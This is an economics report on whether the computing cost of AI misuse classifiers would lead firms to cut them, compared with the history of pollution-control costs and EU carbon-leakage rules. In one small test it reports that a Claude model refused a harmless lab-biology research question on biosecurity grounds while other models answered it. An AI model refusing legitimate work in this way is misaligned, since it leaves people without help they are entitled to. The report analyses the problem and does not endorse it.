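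A firm that dropped its classifier might not change its price at all. In any given month, fewer than one in 20 closed models on OpenRouter changed price. New models often launch at the same price as the ones they replace. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that Claude 4 Sonnet cost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Competition comes mainly from new models. The leading models lose half their share of revenue within about 12 weeks, and newer models from other companies take about four fifths of what they lose. Price changes account for almost none of the loss.

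Most business customers have a main supplier. Demirer and colleagues found that in any month more than half of firms used a single model, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. But these customers can leave quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although its price never changed.

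Some parts of the market are more sensitive to price than others. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes hobbyists and automated software pipelines as very cost-sensitive, and businesses with critical tasks as willing to pay high prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no steady trend. A firm trying to save money would therefore have most reason to remove classifiers from its cheapest models, where they also add the largest percentage to costs. These models are usually less capable and so less dangerous, but a cheap model can match the flagships of a year or two earlier.

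### Open-weight rivals

The developer of an open-weight model pays nothing for classifiers when other companies run the model. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Dropping a classifier to cut a closed model's price by 3% would barely narrow that gap, because a model that costs ten times as much as its open rival would still cost 9.7 times as much.

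Closed models have kept most of the market despite this difference. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that these models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of six times the price of open models. Demirer and colleagues found that the open models' share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, as better open models such as DeepSeek's appeared, but fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. Customers may stay with closed models because benchmarks miss some of their advantages, or because they trust the companies more.

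Hosts of open-weight models come closer to selling identical services. More than 20 companies may sell access to the same model, and a host that added its own classifier would have a cost the others didn't. But customers don't all go to the cheapest host. Demirer and colleagues found large differences between hosts' prices for the same model, partly because faster hosts charge more. Using daily price changes, they estimated that a 1% price cut raised a host's sales by only slightly more than 1%. Customers might respond more strongly if a price difference lasted for months, so this doesn't show that a host could afford a classifier indefinitely.

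A closed model can lose a customer to an open one by refusing to answer. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like chemical, helps remove human cells from clinical samples (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and all four open-weight models they tried answered. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and graded the answers.

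| Model | Reasoning effort | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 |

This small test used one question and one judge, so it doesn't show that open models are better at biology in general. None of them beat Opus 5 at the same effort setting. If classifiers accounted for 5% of the Opus 5 bill, removing them would save 11 cents, and the answer would still cost about 40 times as much as DeepSeek's. The classifiers' false positives matter far more than their running cost to a biologist willing to pay $2.15 for Claude, who probably wouldn't leave over 11 cents but would have to go elsewhere after a refusal.

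### The prize for being first

AI firms also compete to build the most powerful system first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of arriving first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The model assumes that arriving first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

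When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that quits would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

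The number of serious competitors seems to have grown. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is like going from about two equal-sized firms to about five.

In the Chicago model, a firm loses time by investing in safety. If arriving first brought no reward, a firm would have little reason to take resources away from safety. The prize therefore drives the race, and each firm makes it worse by ignoring the harm it does to others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which sharing enough of the prize removes the pressure to deploy a dangerous system early.

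*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize by comparing three racing labs with three labs under a common speed rule. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that risk is 25%. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. These percentages depend on assumed inputs, but the model has no price competition and holds safety spending at 5% of computing, so neither can cause the race.

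The same model gives a rough estimate of what a classifier's computing would be worth in such a race. Each lab uses 45% of its computing to serve customers. If classifiers take 5% of that, switching them off frees 2.25% of the lab's computing. Moving it to research would bring the finish forward by about a week and raise the lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 33.8%. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that would be worth about $4 billion. Anthropic's classifiers would cost at most $1.3 billion over the 18-month race at their early 2026 rate.

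A big enough prize could therefore make even a small saving in computing attractive. But a firm that valued computing this highly would have the same reason to divert it from paying customers, who use about 20 times as much as the classifiers. It would also have reason to buy more before weakening its protection against misuse.

Both models are about accidents and loss of control, not misuse by customers, so they apply only loosely to classifiers. They fit the decision about when to release an AI model somewhat better, because a firm that delays release until its safeguards are ready loses some of its commercial lead. But its researchers can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic had Mythos for about four months before most customers did, so the delay probably slowed its sales more than its research.

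## Did pollution-control costs make factories move?

Stricter pollution rules moved some American production abroad, but most factories stayed where they were and became cleaner. The size of an industry's response depended more on how easily it could move than on how much its pollution controls cost.

### What pollution control cost

The best figures come from a U.S. Census Bureau survey of about 20,000 factories. In 2005 American manufacturers spent $20.7 billion running their pollution controls, including labour, energy and equipment depreciation. That was 0.44% of the value of the goods they shipped.

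| Industry | Cost of running pollution controls, as a share of shipments (2005) |
|---|---|
| Primary metals | 1.14% |
| Paper | 1.10% |
| Chemicals | 0.86% |
| Petroleum and coal products | 0.79% |
| All manufacturing | 0.44% |
| Computers and electronics | 0.17% |
| Machinery | 0.10% |

These are broad categories, and some narrower industries paid much more. The World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)* puts average pollution-control costs in the ten highest-cost industries at roughly 3% of shipments. The average manufacturer spent 16% of shipments on labour, so moving to a site where labour cost a fifth more would cancel out a 3% saving.

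Manufacturers also spent $5.9 billion on new pollution-control equipment in 2005, or 4.6% of their total capital spending. For petroleum and coal products, the share was 16%. The survey stopped being annual after 1994 and last covered 2005, but the burden doesn't seem to have changed much between those years. *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that pollution-control operating costs were below 1% of output in both years.

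The percentages are higher as a share of value added, which excludes the materials and services a firm buys from others. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) puts average pollution-control costs at 1.22% of value added for 1977 to 1986. Publishers of periodicals spent 0.025%, while producers of nonferrous metals such as copper spent 11.8%.

AI safeguards fall within this range. Anthropic's classifiers cost at most 2.7% of its revenue in early 2026, close to the burden on the ten highest-cost industries. Its newer probe system would have cost at most 0.45%, almost exactly the manufacturing average. Subtracting Anthropic's computing bill from its revenue leaves about $7.3 billion of value added for those six months, so the upper figures become about 6% and 1% of value added. (Subtracting its other purchases too would raise both.)

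### Why early studies found so little movement

By the early 1990s the United States was spending more than $125 billion a year, about 2.1% of its GDP, complying with federal environmental rules, and many people blamed those rules for the trade deficit. In *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) found more than 100 studies that might bear on the question, but hardly any two examined the same problem. The estimated effects of regulation on trade and factory location were small, statistically insignificant or not robust, and they concluded that little evidence supported the belief that regulation greatly harmed competitiveness.

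The usual explanation was that pollution control cost too little to matter. Levinson and Taylor suspected a fault in the measurements instead. When strict rules drive the dirtiest producers out of a country, those producers also drop out of its cost statistics, which lowers the average cost recorded there.

Suppose a sector contains a clean industry and a dirty one, each with value added of $100 million. The clean industry spends $1 million on pollution control and the dirty one spends $9 million, so pollution control averages 5% of the sector's value added. A new rule then raises both costs by half. If both industries stay, the average rises to 7.5%. But if the dirty industry closes and its customers buy from abroad, the average falls to 1.5%. A researcher who looked only at the sector's totals would see imports rising as pollution-control costs fell, and might conclude that regulation had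 not contributed to the rise in imports.

American manufacturing as a whole shifted towards cleaner industries between 1974 and 1994, so the official figures for its average pollution-control cost understated the burden of regulation. Levinson and Taylor recalculated that cost as if the mix of industries had never changed, and got higher figures. They couldn't tell how much of the shift regulation had caused.

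Comparing different industries at a single point in time was also misleading. The United States imported dirty goods from Canada, which had strict rules of its own, and relatively clean goods from Mexico. This seems the opposite of what would happen if lax rules attracted dirty industry. The reason is probably that Canada had the natural resources that dirty industries use, while Mexico had cheap labour. Because these advantages change slowly, Levinson and Taylor followed the same industries over time and checked whether those whose pollution-control costs rose most also lost the most business to imports.

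### How much production moved

One study covered about 130 manufacturing industries and their trade with Mexico and Canada from 1977 to 1986, when the average industry's pollution-control costs roughly doubled as a share of value added. Net imports (imports minus exports) rose most in the industries whose costs rose most. Each one-percentage-point rise in costs as a share of value added was associated with a rise in net imports from Mexico equal to 0.06% of the industry's shipments, and a rise in net imports from Canada equal to 0.53%.

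Following industries over time doesn't solve the problem of disappearing dirty producers, so Levinson and Taylor made a second set of estimates using changes in regulation that an industry was unlikely to have caused. If an industry is concentrated in certain states, the rules it faces will change when other industries there pollute more or residents become richer, whatever is happening to its own trade. This method gave larger effects, 0.14% for Mexico and 0.79% for Canada.

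The table shows the results of both methods for the 20 industries whose pollution-control costs rose most, by an average of 2.7 percentage points of value added. The amounts are averages per industry in 1982 dollars.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in net imports, following industries over time | $37 million | $302 million |
| Rise in net imports, using state differences | $82 million | $453 million |
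| Growth in two-way trade | $143 million | $595 million |

A 2004 version of the paper gave $38 million and $85 million for Mexico. In its abstract, Levinson and Taylor wrote that the effect in these 20 industries amounted to more than half of the growth in trade. They dropped that sentence from the 2008 abstract and reported instead that the effect for the average industry was 10% of the growth. The estimates had hardly changed, but in the 2008 paper they warn that a relationship estimated across all industries may not hold for extreme cases, which is a good reason to put less weight on the result for those 20.

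The comparison with trade growth also makes the effect seem larger than it was, because the United States traded little with Mexico at the time. The 20 industries shipped an average of $21 billion of goods a year each. The estimated rise in net imports from both countries together was between 1.6% and 2.5% of that. So even in the hardest-hit industries, an extra cost of 2.7% of value added drove only a small part of production to these two neighbours. (Some may have gone to other countries, which the study didn't cover.)

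The larger estimates are less secure than the smaller ones because they assume that conditions in a state affect an industry's trade only through regulation, and they fail the Sargan test, a standard check of that assumption. But they stayed larger than the simple estimates in every variation that Levinson and Taylor tried, and there is a clear reason to expect the simple estimates to be too low. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, though it seems well established that there was one.

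### Which industries could leave

If small costs explained the early results, the industries with the highest costs should have been the most sensitive to a cost increase. Ederington, Levinson and Minier tested this on 382 industries from 1978 to 1992 in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) and found that high-cost industries were, if anything, less sensitive.

Ederington and colleagues traced the difference to mobility, which they measured in three ways: the cost of transporting the product, the amount invested in buildings, and how closely an industry's firms cluster. Cement, with its high transport costs and expensive plants, is among the least mobile industries. The most polluting industries also tended to be hard to move. Once the researchers allowed for mobility, the apparent effect of high pollution-control costs almost disappeared.

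Mobility made a large difference. In an industry typical on all three measures of mobility, a one-percentage-point rise in pollution-control costs as a share of materials spending raised net imports as a share of shipments by 0.96 points. The increase was 1.5 points in a highly mobile industry and only 0.2 in an immobile one. These figures aren't directly comparable with Levinson and Taylor's because costs here are a share of materials spending. When all three measures were tested together, only the money tied up in buildings remained statistically significant.

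Higher American pollution-control costs increased net imports from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but had no significant effect on trade with countries inside it. Rich countries were probably tightening their own rules at about the same time, so a firm that moved to one would have gained little. Most American trade was with rich countries, so an average over all trade hid the effect.

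Moving within a country is easier still, because the firm keeps the same currency and customers and pays no tariffs. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, used American air-pollution law to measure this kind of movement. After 1970 the EPA set national limits for several pollutants, and counties whose air exceeded a limit had to regulate emitters of that pollutant more strictly. A factory that made a substantial investment in one of these counties had to install the most effective pollution-control equipment, and from 1977 it also had to find an offsetting cut in emissions within the county. In cleaner counties, a large investment required only cheaper equipment, and existing plants were essentially unregulated.

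Greenstone compared polluting factories in counties with strict and lax pollution rules, using 1.75 million factory records. Data on non-polluting factories in the same counties helped separate the effect of regulation from local booms and recessions. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the lax ones.

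Those numbers overstate what the country lost. If a factory with 100 workers moves from a strict county to a lax one, the strict county loses 100 jobs and the lax one gains 100. The gap between them grows by 200, although national employment hasn't changed. Greenstone also describes the losses as modest compared with total American manufacturing. Still, the numbers show that polluting industry grew more slowly where the rules were stricter, even when laxer rules were only a county or two away.

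The economist Rema Hanna found in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) that multinationals whose American plants faced stricter air rules under the same law increased their foreign assets and output. They did not particularly favour developing countries, which suggests they expanded where they already had good reasons to operate rather than looking for the weakest rules.

### Moving the dirty work

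Pollution can move abroad even if no firm builds a factory there. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle lead-acid batteries, such as those in cars. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, found that airborne lead fell sharply near these plants, while American exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly. They also found that Mexican recyclers increased production compared with similar industries.

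NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021) reports that birth outcomes then worsened within two miles of the Mexican plants, compared with areas slightly farther away, and that more babies had low birthweight. A regulator who looked only at American air would have missed this harm when judging the new limit.

Battery recycling is one of the clearest recorded cases of pollution-control costs pushing industry abroad. Tanaka and colleagues note that there had been little evidence of such shifts from rich countries to poor ones. Moving was also easy in this case, because Mexico already had recycling plants and borders the United States.

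Other American firms bought more of their dirty goods from abroad. Li and Zhou (2014), in *Offshoring Production or Offshoring Pollution?*, matched the imports of American manufacturers with the toxic emissions of their plants at home. When the share of a firm's imports that came from low-wage countries was ten percentage points higher, its American plants emitted 5.8% less and spent less on pollution control. Most of these imports came from independent suppliers. Less than 1% of a typical firm's imports came from low-wage-country companies in which it had a stake.

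Li and Zhou estimate that imports from low-wage countries can account for about 14% of the fall in American toxic emissions between 2002 and 2009. Regulation may account for less than that, because these countries had cheap labour as well as weak environmental rules. A firm that moved production there to save on wages would also have cut its American emissions.

### Why most industry stayed

Economists distinguish the pollution haven effect from the pollution haven hypothesis. The effect is the finding that stricter rules reduce a country's net exports or investment, other things equal. The hypothesis is a stronger claim, that freer trade will cause polluting industry to move from rich countries with strict rules to poor countries with lax ones. The studies of trade with Mexico and Canada support the effect. The hypothesis would also require differences in regulation to outweigh differences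 in wages, resources, transport and everything else that affects where factories locate.

*Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2015) examines why emissions of the most common air pollutants from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, while manufacturing output grew substantially. If dirty industry had left the United States wholesale, the fall would have come mainly from a change in what American factories made. Shapiro and Walker divided output into 1,440 products and calculated what emissions would have been if each product had remained as dirty as it was in 1990. The changing mix of products explained almost none of the fall, nearly all of which came from making the same products with less pollution.

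They then used a model of the economy to separate the effects of regulation from those of trade, productivity and changing tastes. Regulation explained at least 75% of the fall in emissions. They expressed all the overlapping rules as a single implied tax on pollution, which more than doubled over the period. The implied tax on carbon dioxide, which was not regulated at the time, hardly changed.

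This doesn't quite contradict Li and Zhou's 14%, which is for toxic chemicals rather than common air pollutants. A firm can also import a dirty component and still make the finished product at home. Its emissions per product then fall as if it had cleaned up its own process, so Shapiro and Walker's method would miss some of the production that moved. But only a great deal of this hidden offshoring would overturn their result. Most factories that faced stricter rules seem to have paid for the controls and kept operating.

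### How an AI firm could move

An AI firm could try to escape a safeguard rule by moving its headquarters, withdrawing its product from the place with the rule, or serving customers there from abroad.

AI firms are mobile by some of the measures that mattered for factories, but not by others. Sending an answer to a customer costs almost nothing. But data centres are expensive, and the researchers who develop leading models are concentrated in a few places, above all around San Francisco. A firm could move only its headquarters and leave its data centres where they are, although it might lose researchers who didn't want to follow.

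In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so moving away would not exempt a company. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether OpenAI was right. OpenAI objected to the bill as a whole, not to the cost of running a misuse filter.

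AI companies have also considered moving for reasons that had less to do with safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because state officials might block the company's planned restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, did move its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, but apparently to improve its access to foreign investment and technology.

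A move would have to go smoothly to be worth it for Anthropic, because losing even a week of growth could cost the company more than running its classifiers for six months. But the saving on classifiers would continue every year, so a firm that expected a strict rule to last might accept a costly move.

Withdrawing a product is quicker than relocating, and AI firms have done it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable models in the European Union because it found regulation there too unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about whether Meta could train its models on Europeans' posts.

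The best-known threat came in May 2023 from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. He objected that the draft might place heavy obligations on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's, an issue closer to safeguards than the privacy disputes are. But he was worried that OpenAI might be unable to comply, not that a particular safeguard would cost too much.

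A firm would be unlikely to leave a large market over the cost of running a classifier. If Anthropic withdrew from a country to avoid running its classifiers there, it would normally give up a margin of at least 45 cents on each dollar of revenue to save less than three cents. A firm short of computing power would lose less, because it could use the freed machines to serve customers elsewhere. Fines, legal uncertainty and a long wait for approval are more plausible reasons for withdrawing, especially from a small market.

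A firm that serves customers from abroad can keep the revenue and may also be able to ignore the rule. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about its handling of personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. This was another privacy case, but a foreign firm could make the same argument against a rule about misuse safeguards.

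In that case, as with the batteries, the work could move without any company relocating. A customer whose request is blocked at home can send it to a foreign provider in seconds, or download an open-weight model. The domestic firm would still run its classifier and obey the law, and it would record less misuse.

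## At what cost share do climate rules expect firms to leave?

A 2009 EU rule set the threshold at 5% of value added. If an industry's carbon costs reached that share and it also traded enough outside the EU, the EU treated it as likely to move abroad and gave it free pollution permits to keep it in Europe. Researchers have since found little sign of firms leaving. But free permits have spared most heavy industry from paying the carbon price, so nobody knows how many firms would have left without them.

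### The European tests

The EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, began in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Each year their owners must hand over one permit for every ton of carbon dioxide they emitted. The EU caps the total number of permits, and firms can trade them. At first, manufacturers got most of their permits free. When the EU planned to auction more of them from 2013, industries with high emissions warned of carbon leakage, the movement of production and emissions to places without a carbon price. Lawmakers agreed to keep giving free permits to industries at risk of leakage.

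The 2009 test for that risk used two measures. Carbon cost was what an industry would pay for permits at €30 a ton and for the resulting rise in its electricity bill, as a share of its value added. Trade intensity was its exports plus imports divided by its turnover plus imports, counting only trade with countries outside the EU. An industry qualified if its carbon cost was at least 5% and its trade intensity was above 10%, or if either measure was above 30%.

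Since 2021 the EU has instead multiplied two measures. According to the European Commission's *Carbon leakage*, an industry qualifies if its trade intensity times its emissions intensity (in kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added) exceeds 0.2. If the result is between 0.15 and 0.2, officials also consider the industry's profit margins and how easily it could cut emissions.

Here are both tests for two industries with invented figures, one resembling cement and the other cars.

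| | Cement-like | Car-like |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | €1 billion | €100 billion |
| Emissions, including from electricity | 16 million tons | 10 million tons |
| Carbon cost at €30 a ton | €480 million | €300 million |
| Carbon cost as a share of value added | 48% | 0.3% |
| Exports plus imports | €0.2 billion | €200 billion |
| Turnover plus imports | €2.5 billion | €500 billion |
| Trade intensity | 8% | 40% |
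| 2009 test | Qualifies on cost | Qualifies on trade |
| Emissions intensity (kg per euro) | 16 | 0.1 |
| Trade intensity × emissions intensity | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| Current test | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |

The car makers qualified in 2009 even though carbon would have cost them almost nothing. The current test excludes them, but it can still favour an industry with low carbon costs over one with high carbon costs. In the European Commission's *EU ETS phase 4 Preliminary Carbon Leakage List* (2018), hard coal mining scores 0.250 and lignite mining 0.052. At €30 a ton, carbon would cost hard coal miners about 1.2% of value added and lignite miners about 9.2%. Hard coal qualifies because it is heavily traded across the EU's borders, while hardly any lignite is.

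The cost threshold under the current rule therefore depends on trade intensity. At a carbon price of €30 a ton, an industry with a trade intensity of 10% qualifies once its carbon cost exceeds 6% of value added, while one with a trade intensity of 50% qualifies above 1.2%.

*From Free to Fee* (Alder, Franzmeyer and Hattemer, 2025) gives the example of a steelworks that makes 200,000 tons a year. It gets 324,000 free permits if its industry qualifies and 97,200 if it doesn't. At €30 per permit, the difference is worth €6.8 million a year, or €34 per ton of steel.

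California, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand all adopted versions of the EU's two measures. The Waxman-Markey bill, a 2009 American carbon-trading proposal that never became law, would have used them too.

### What managers said they would do

The EU set its thresholds without evidence that they matched the risk of firms leaving. *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2013) assessed that risk through telephone interviews with managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries. Interviewers asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move part of its production elsewhere or close the site, assuming it got no free permits, and scored the answers from 1 (no harm) to 5 (complete closure). A score of 3 meant losing at least 10% of production or jobs.

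The average score was 1.87 overall and 2.14 for firms in the carbon market. No industry's average firm expected to close and leave. Makers of glass, steel and cement were among the most vulnerable, while car makers were less vulnerable than average.

Carbon costs predicted which firms expected to cut back, but trade intensity did not. Industries with carbon costs above 30% of value added were significantly more vulnerable than those that failed the test. Industries with costs between 5% and 30% were too, if their trade intensity was above 30%. Those with costs in the same range but trade intensity between 10% and 30%, which had qualified through the combined 5% and 10% thresholds, were no more vulnerable than industries that failed.

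Most of the industries that qualified did so on trade alone, with carbon costs below 5%, and they were no more vulnerable either. Overall, the test exempted industries responsible for about 85% of industrial emissions from full auctioning.

Free permits may be wasted even on a firm that is likely to leave. Suppose one firm has a 60% chance of leaving with or without free permits, and another has a 20% chance without them and a 5% chance with them. The permits achieve nothing at the first firm, though it is three times as likely to leave without them. Most firms in the sample said free permits would make no difference to their plans.

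Martin and colleagues estimated that the rules for 2013 onwards put 6.9% of jobs at firms in the EU carbon market at risk from relocation. Giving the same number of free permits to the firms whose decisions they would change most would have cut this to 2.9%. Alternatively, the EU could have kept the risk at 6.9% while giving away permits for 1.6% of emissions instead of 52%. No government could do quite this well, because firms would exaggerate their readiness to leave. But allocating permits by a simple formula based on a firm's past emissions and number of employees would have cut the risk to 4.6%.

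These estimates depend on what managers predicted in 2009, and managers had a reason to exaggerate the harm from carbon pricing. The researchers tried to limit this by not telling managers that their answers would be scored. The researchers also found that when energy prices rose relative to prices abroad, employment did worse in industries with higher scores. If managers still exaggerated, the true risk was lower than estimated and the free permits were even more wasteful.

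### What firms did

Trade figures have not shown the leakage that industry feared. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, tested whether industries with higher emission costs imported more or exported less, both overall and in trade with particular countries, and found no evidence that they did. In an early version of the study, they put the carbon cost contained in a product at between 0.1% and 50% of its price, a range wide enough for an effect to show up.

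The evidence on foreign investment is harder to interpret. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, compared German multinationals in the carbon market with similar ones outside it. They estimated that the market's average effect on investment outside the EU was close to zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. A small group of firms with relatively little capital in buildings and machinery increased that investment by 52%, give or take 47 percentage points. These firms had low emissions and weren't in the energy-intensive industries the EU was trying to protect.

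Koch told Clean Energy Wire that relocating is expensive for energy-intensive firms because they have so much capital invested in their plants. As in the United States, ease of moving seems to have mattered more than cost.

The most detailed study, *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024), followed French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. Whether the carbon market covered a firm depended partly on the size of its individual plants, so a firm with one 25-megawatt plant and one 5-megawatt plant was covered, but a firm with two 15-megawatt plants was not. This made it possible to match 149 covered firms with similar uncovered firms in the same industry.

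The covered firms cut their emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and 16% in 2008–2012, relative to their matches. They seem to have done this by investing in cleaner equipment. They didn't import more, or switch to imports that took more carbon to produce. Neither value added nor employment detectably fell. The value-added estimate for the first period is too imprecise to show much, since it is consistent with a fall of up to about 20%. For the second period, the central estimate is a rise of 10%, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 6%.

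*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024), however, found that when multinationals faced higher carbon prices in Europe, their African subsidiaries emitted more. The companies also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment stayed the same. This looks like leakage inside companies that could already produce elsewhere, which comparing French firms with their French neighbours could easily miss. The Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024) reports no significant evidence that German firms moved production to countries with laxer climate policy, although high-emission firms already had an unusually large presence outside Europe before the reforms it examined.

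### Did free permits hide the effect?

The obvious objection to these studies is that most of the firms got their permits free, so they had little reason to leave. The think tank Bruegel found that makers of metals, minerals, chemicals and paper often received more permits than they needed and made large windfall profits.

But a free permit is still worth money, as it was to the Spanish power companies. A manufacturer that moved a third of its production abroad could generally keep all its permits and sell those it no longer needed. Under the rules that applied from 2013, it lost half of them only if production fell by at least 50%. Free permits were therefore a strong reason not to close a factory, but a much weaker reason not to shift some of its output. If carbon costs had been pushing production abroad, partial shifts should have shown up in the trade figures. Low permit prices probably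 explain the absence of such shifts better than free permits do. For most of 2008–2012 a permit cost between €8 and €15, at most half the price assumed in the EU's test.

When the test changed in 2021, some industries lost some of their free permits while others kept theirs, which made it possible to study the objection directly. For the firms that lost permits, free permits fell from 111% of emissions in 2020 to 54% in 2021. A 2026 version of the study by Alder and colleagues found that these firms cut emissions by more than 14% relative to firms that kept their permits, and that their revenue, employment and assets fell by similar amounts. This is the best evidence that free permits had been hiding an effect.

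Revenue fell by a seventh, which is surprisingly large for the cost involved. In the 2025 version, the average firm that lost permits emitted 34,052 tons a year and had a turnover of about €3 billion. Even at €100 a ton, losing permits for 57% of those emissions would have cost it about €2 million a year, less than 0.1% of turnover. A few giant companies raise the average turnover, so the cost was probably a larger share for a typical firm, but it still seems too small to explain the fall. The two groups also differed in size and industry, and the period included both the pandemic and Europe's energy crisis, so something else may explain part of the difference. Alder and colleagues think firms dropped their least productive product lines, which would reduce output without moving it abroad.

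German data on the same kind of reform gave a different result. *Mitigation versus Competitiveness?* (Köveker and Sogalla, 2025) found that firms that received fewer free permits emitted less per unit of output, mainly by using energy more efficiently. It found no significant effect on their sales, jobs, investment or exports. In France, *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics* (Marchioro) found that plants facing larger cuts in free permits reduced emissions more, but that some of the reduction came from plants closing and firms shifting production between sites.

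The objection is therefore partly right. Taking permits away closed some plants and may have reduced output, but it hasn't led large numbers of firms to leave. The carbon price has also had a growing effect on emissions. Bogachev and Venmans (2026) estimate that, in a sample of mostly small companies, the carbon market cut industrial emissions by 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020 and 41% in 2021–2023.

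### The border charge

The industries with the highest carbon costs have not yet had to pay the full carbon price. Carbon Market Watch's *Era of European industry free lunches needs to stop* (2026) reports that energy-intensive industry has paid nothing for 97% of its emissions since 2021. Carbon Market Watch campaigns against free permits, but the Commission's rules also promise the most exposed industries a full allocation of free permits until 2030, up to a benchmark set by the cleanest plants.

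In January 2026 the EU began charging importers of some carbon-intensive goods, including steel and cement, for the carbon emitted in producing them. This border charge is meant to gradually replace free permits. Foreign rivals selling in Europe would then bear a similar cost to European producers, but the charge does not help European firms compete abroad.

It is too early to tell whether the charge keeps production in Europe, since it is less than a year old and free permits remain widespread. So far the clearest response has been political. Frontier Economics (2026) reported in March that the chemical industry and several member states had suggested prolonging free permits, weakening the carbon price or even abandoning the carbon market. By August, Carbon Market Watch was complaining that the Commission's latest proposal still included no plan to end free permits. Firms that can credibly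 threaten to leave may get the rule changed without having to leave.

### Two different 5 per cents

Amodei's "close to 5%" is a share of inference cost, so it isn't directly comparable to the EU's 5% threshold, which is a share of value added. Value added includes wages and profits that inference cost leaves out.

Converting a share of value added into a share of inference cost requires a firm's accounts. Anthropic had roughly $7.3 billion of value added in the first half of 2026, and 5% of that is $367 million. This equals 4.1% of its inference cost if all its computing went on inference, and 10.3% if only 40% did. For Anthropic, the EU's 5% of value added could therefore have been slightly less than Amodei's 5% of inference cost or about twice as much.

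The conversion would differ for another firm. Anthropic rents much of its computing, and rent counts as a purchase that reduces value added. A developer that owned its data centres would have higher value added from the same sales, so the cost of an identical classifier would be a smaller share of it. The EU also calculates its percentage for a whole industry, while Amodei's covers some of one company's models.

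The EU used the threshold of 5% of value added to decide who should get help. Managers in industries just above it were often no more likely to expect cutbacks than those below it, so even if the costs were measured against a common base, 5% would not be the point at which firms leave.

### An AI firm under the EU's tests

Official figures for the AI industry's trade intensity would be hard to compile, but it must be high, since developers sell the same models around the world. If it were 60%, the industry would have qualified for help in 2009 however little its safeguards cost, as car makers did.

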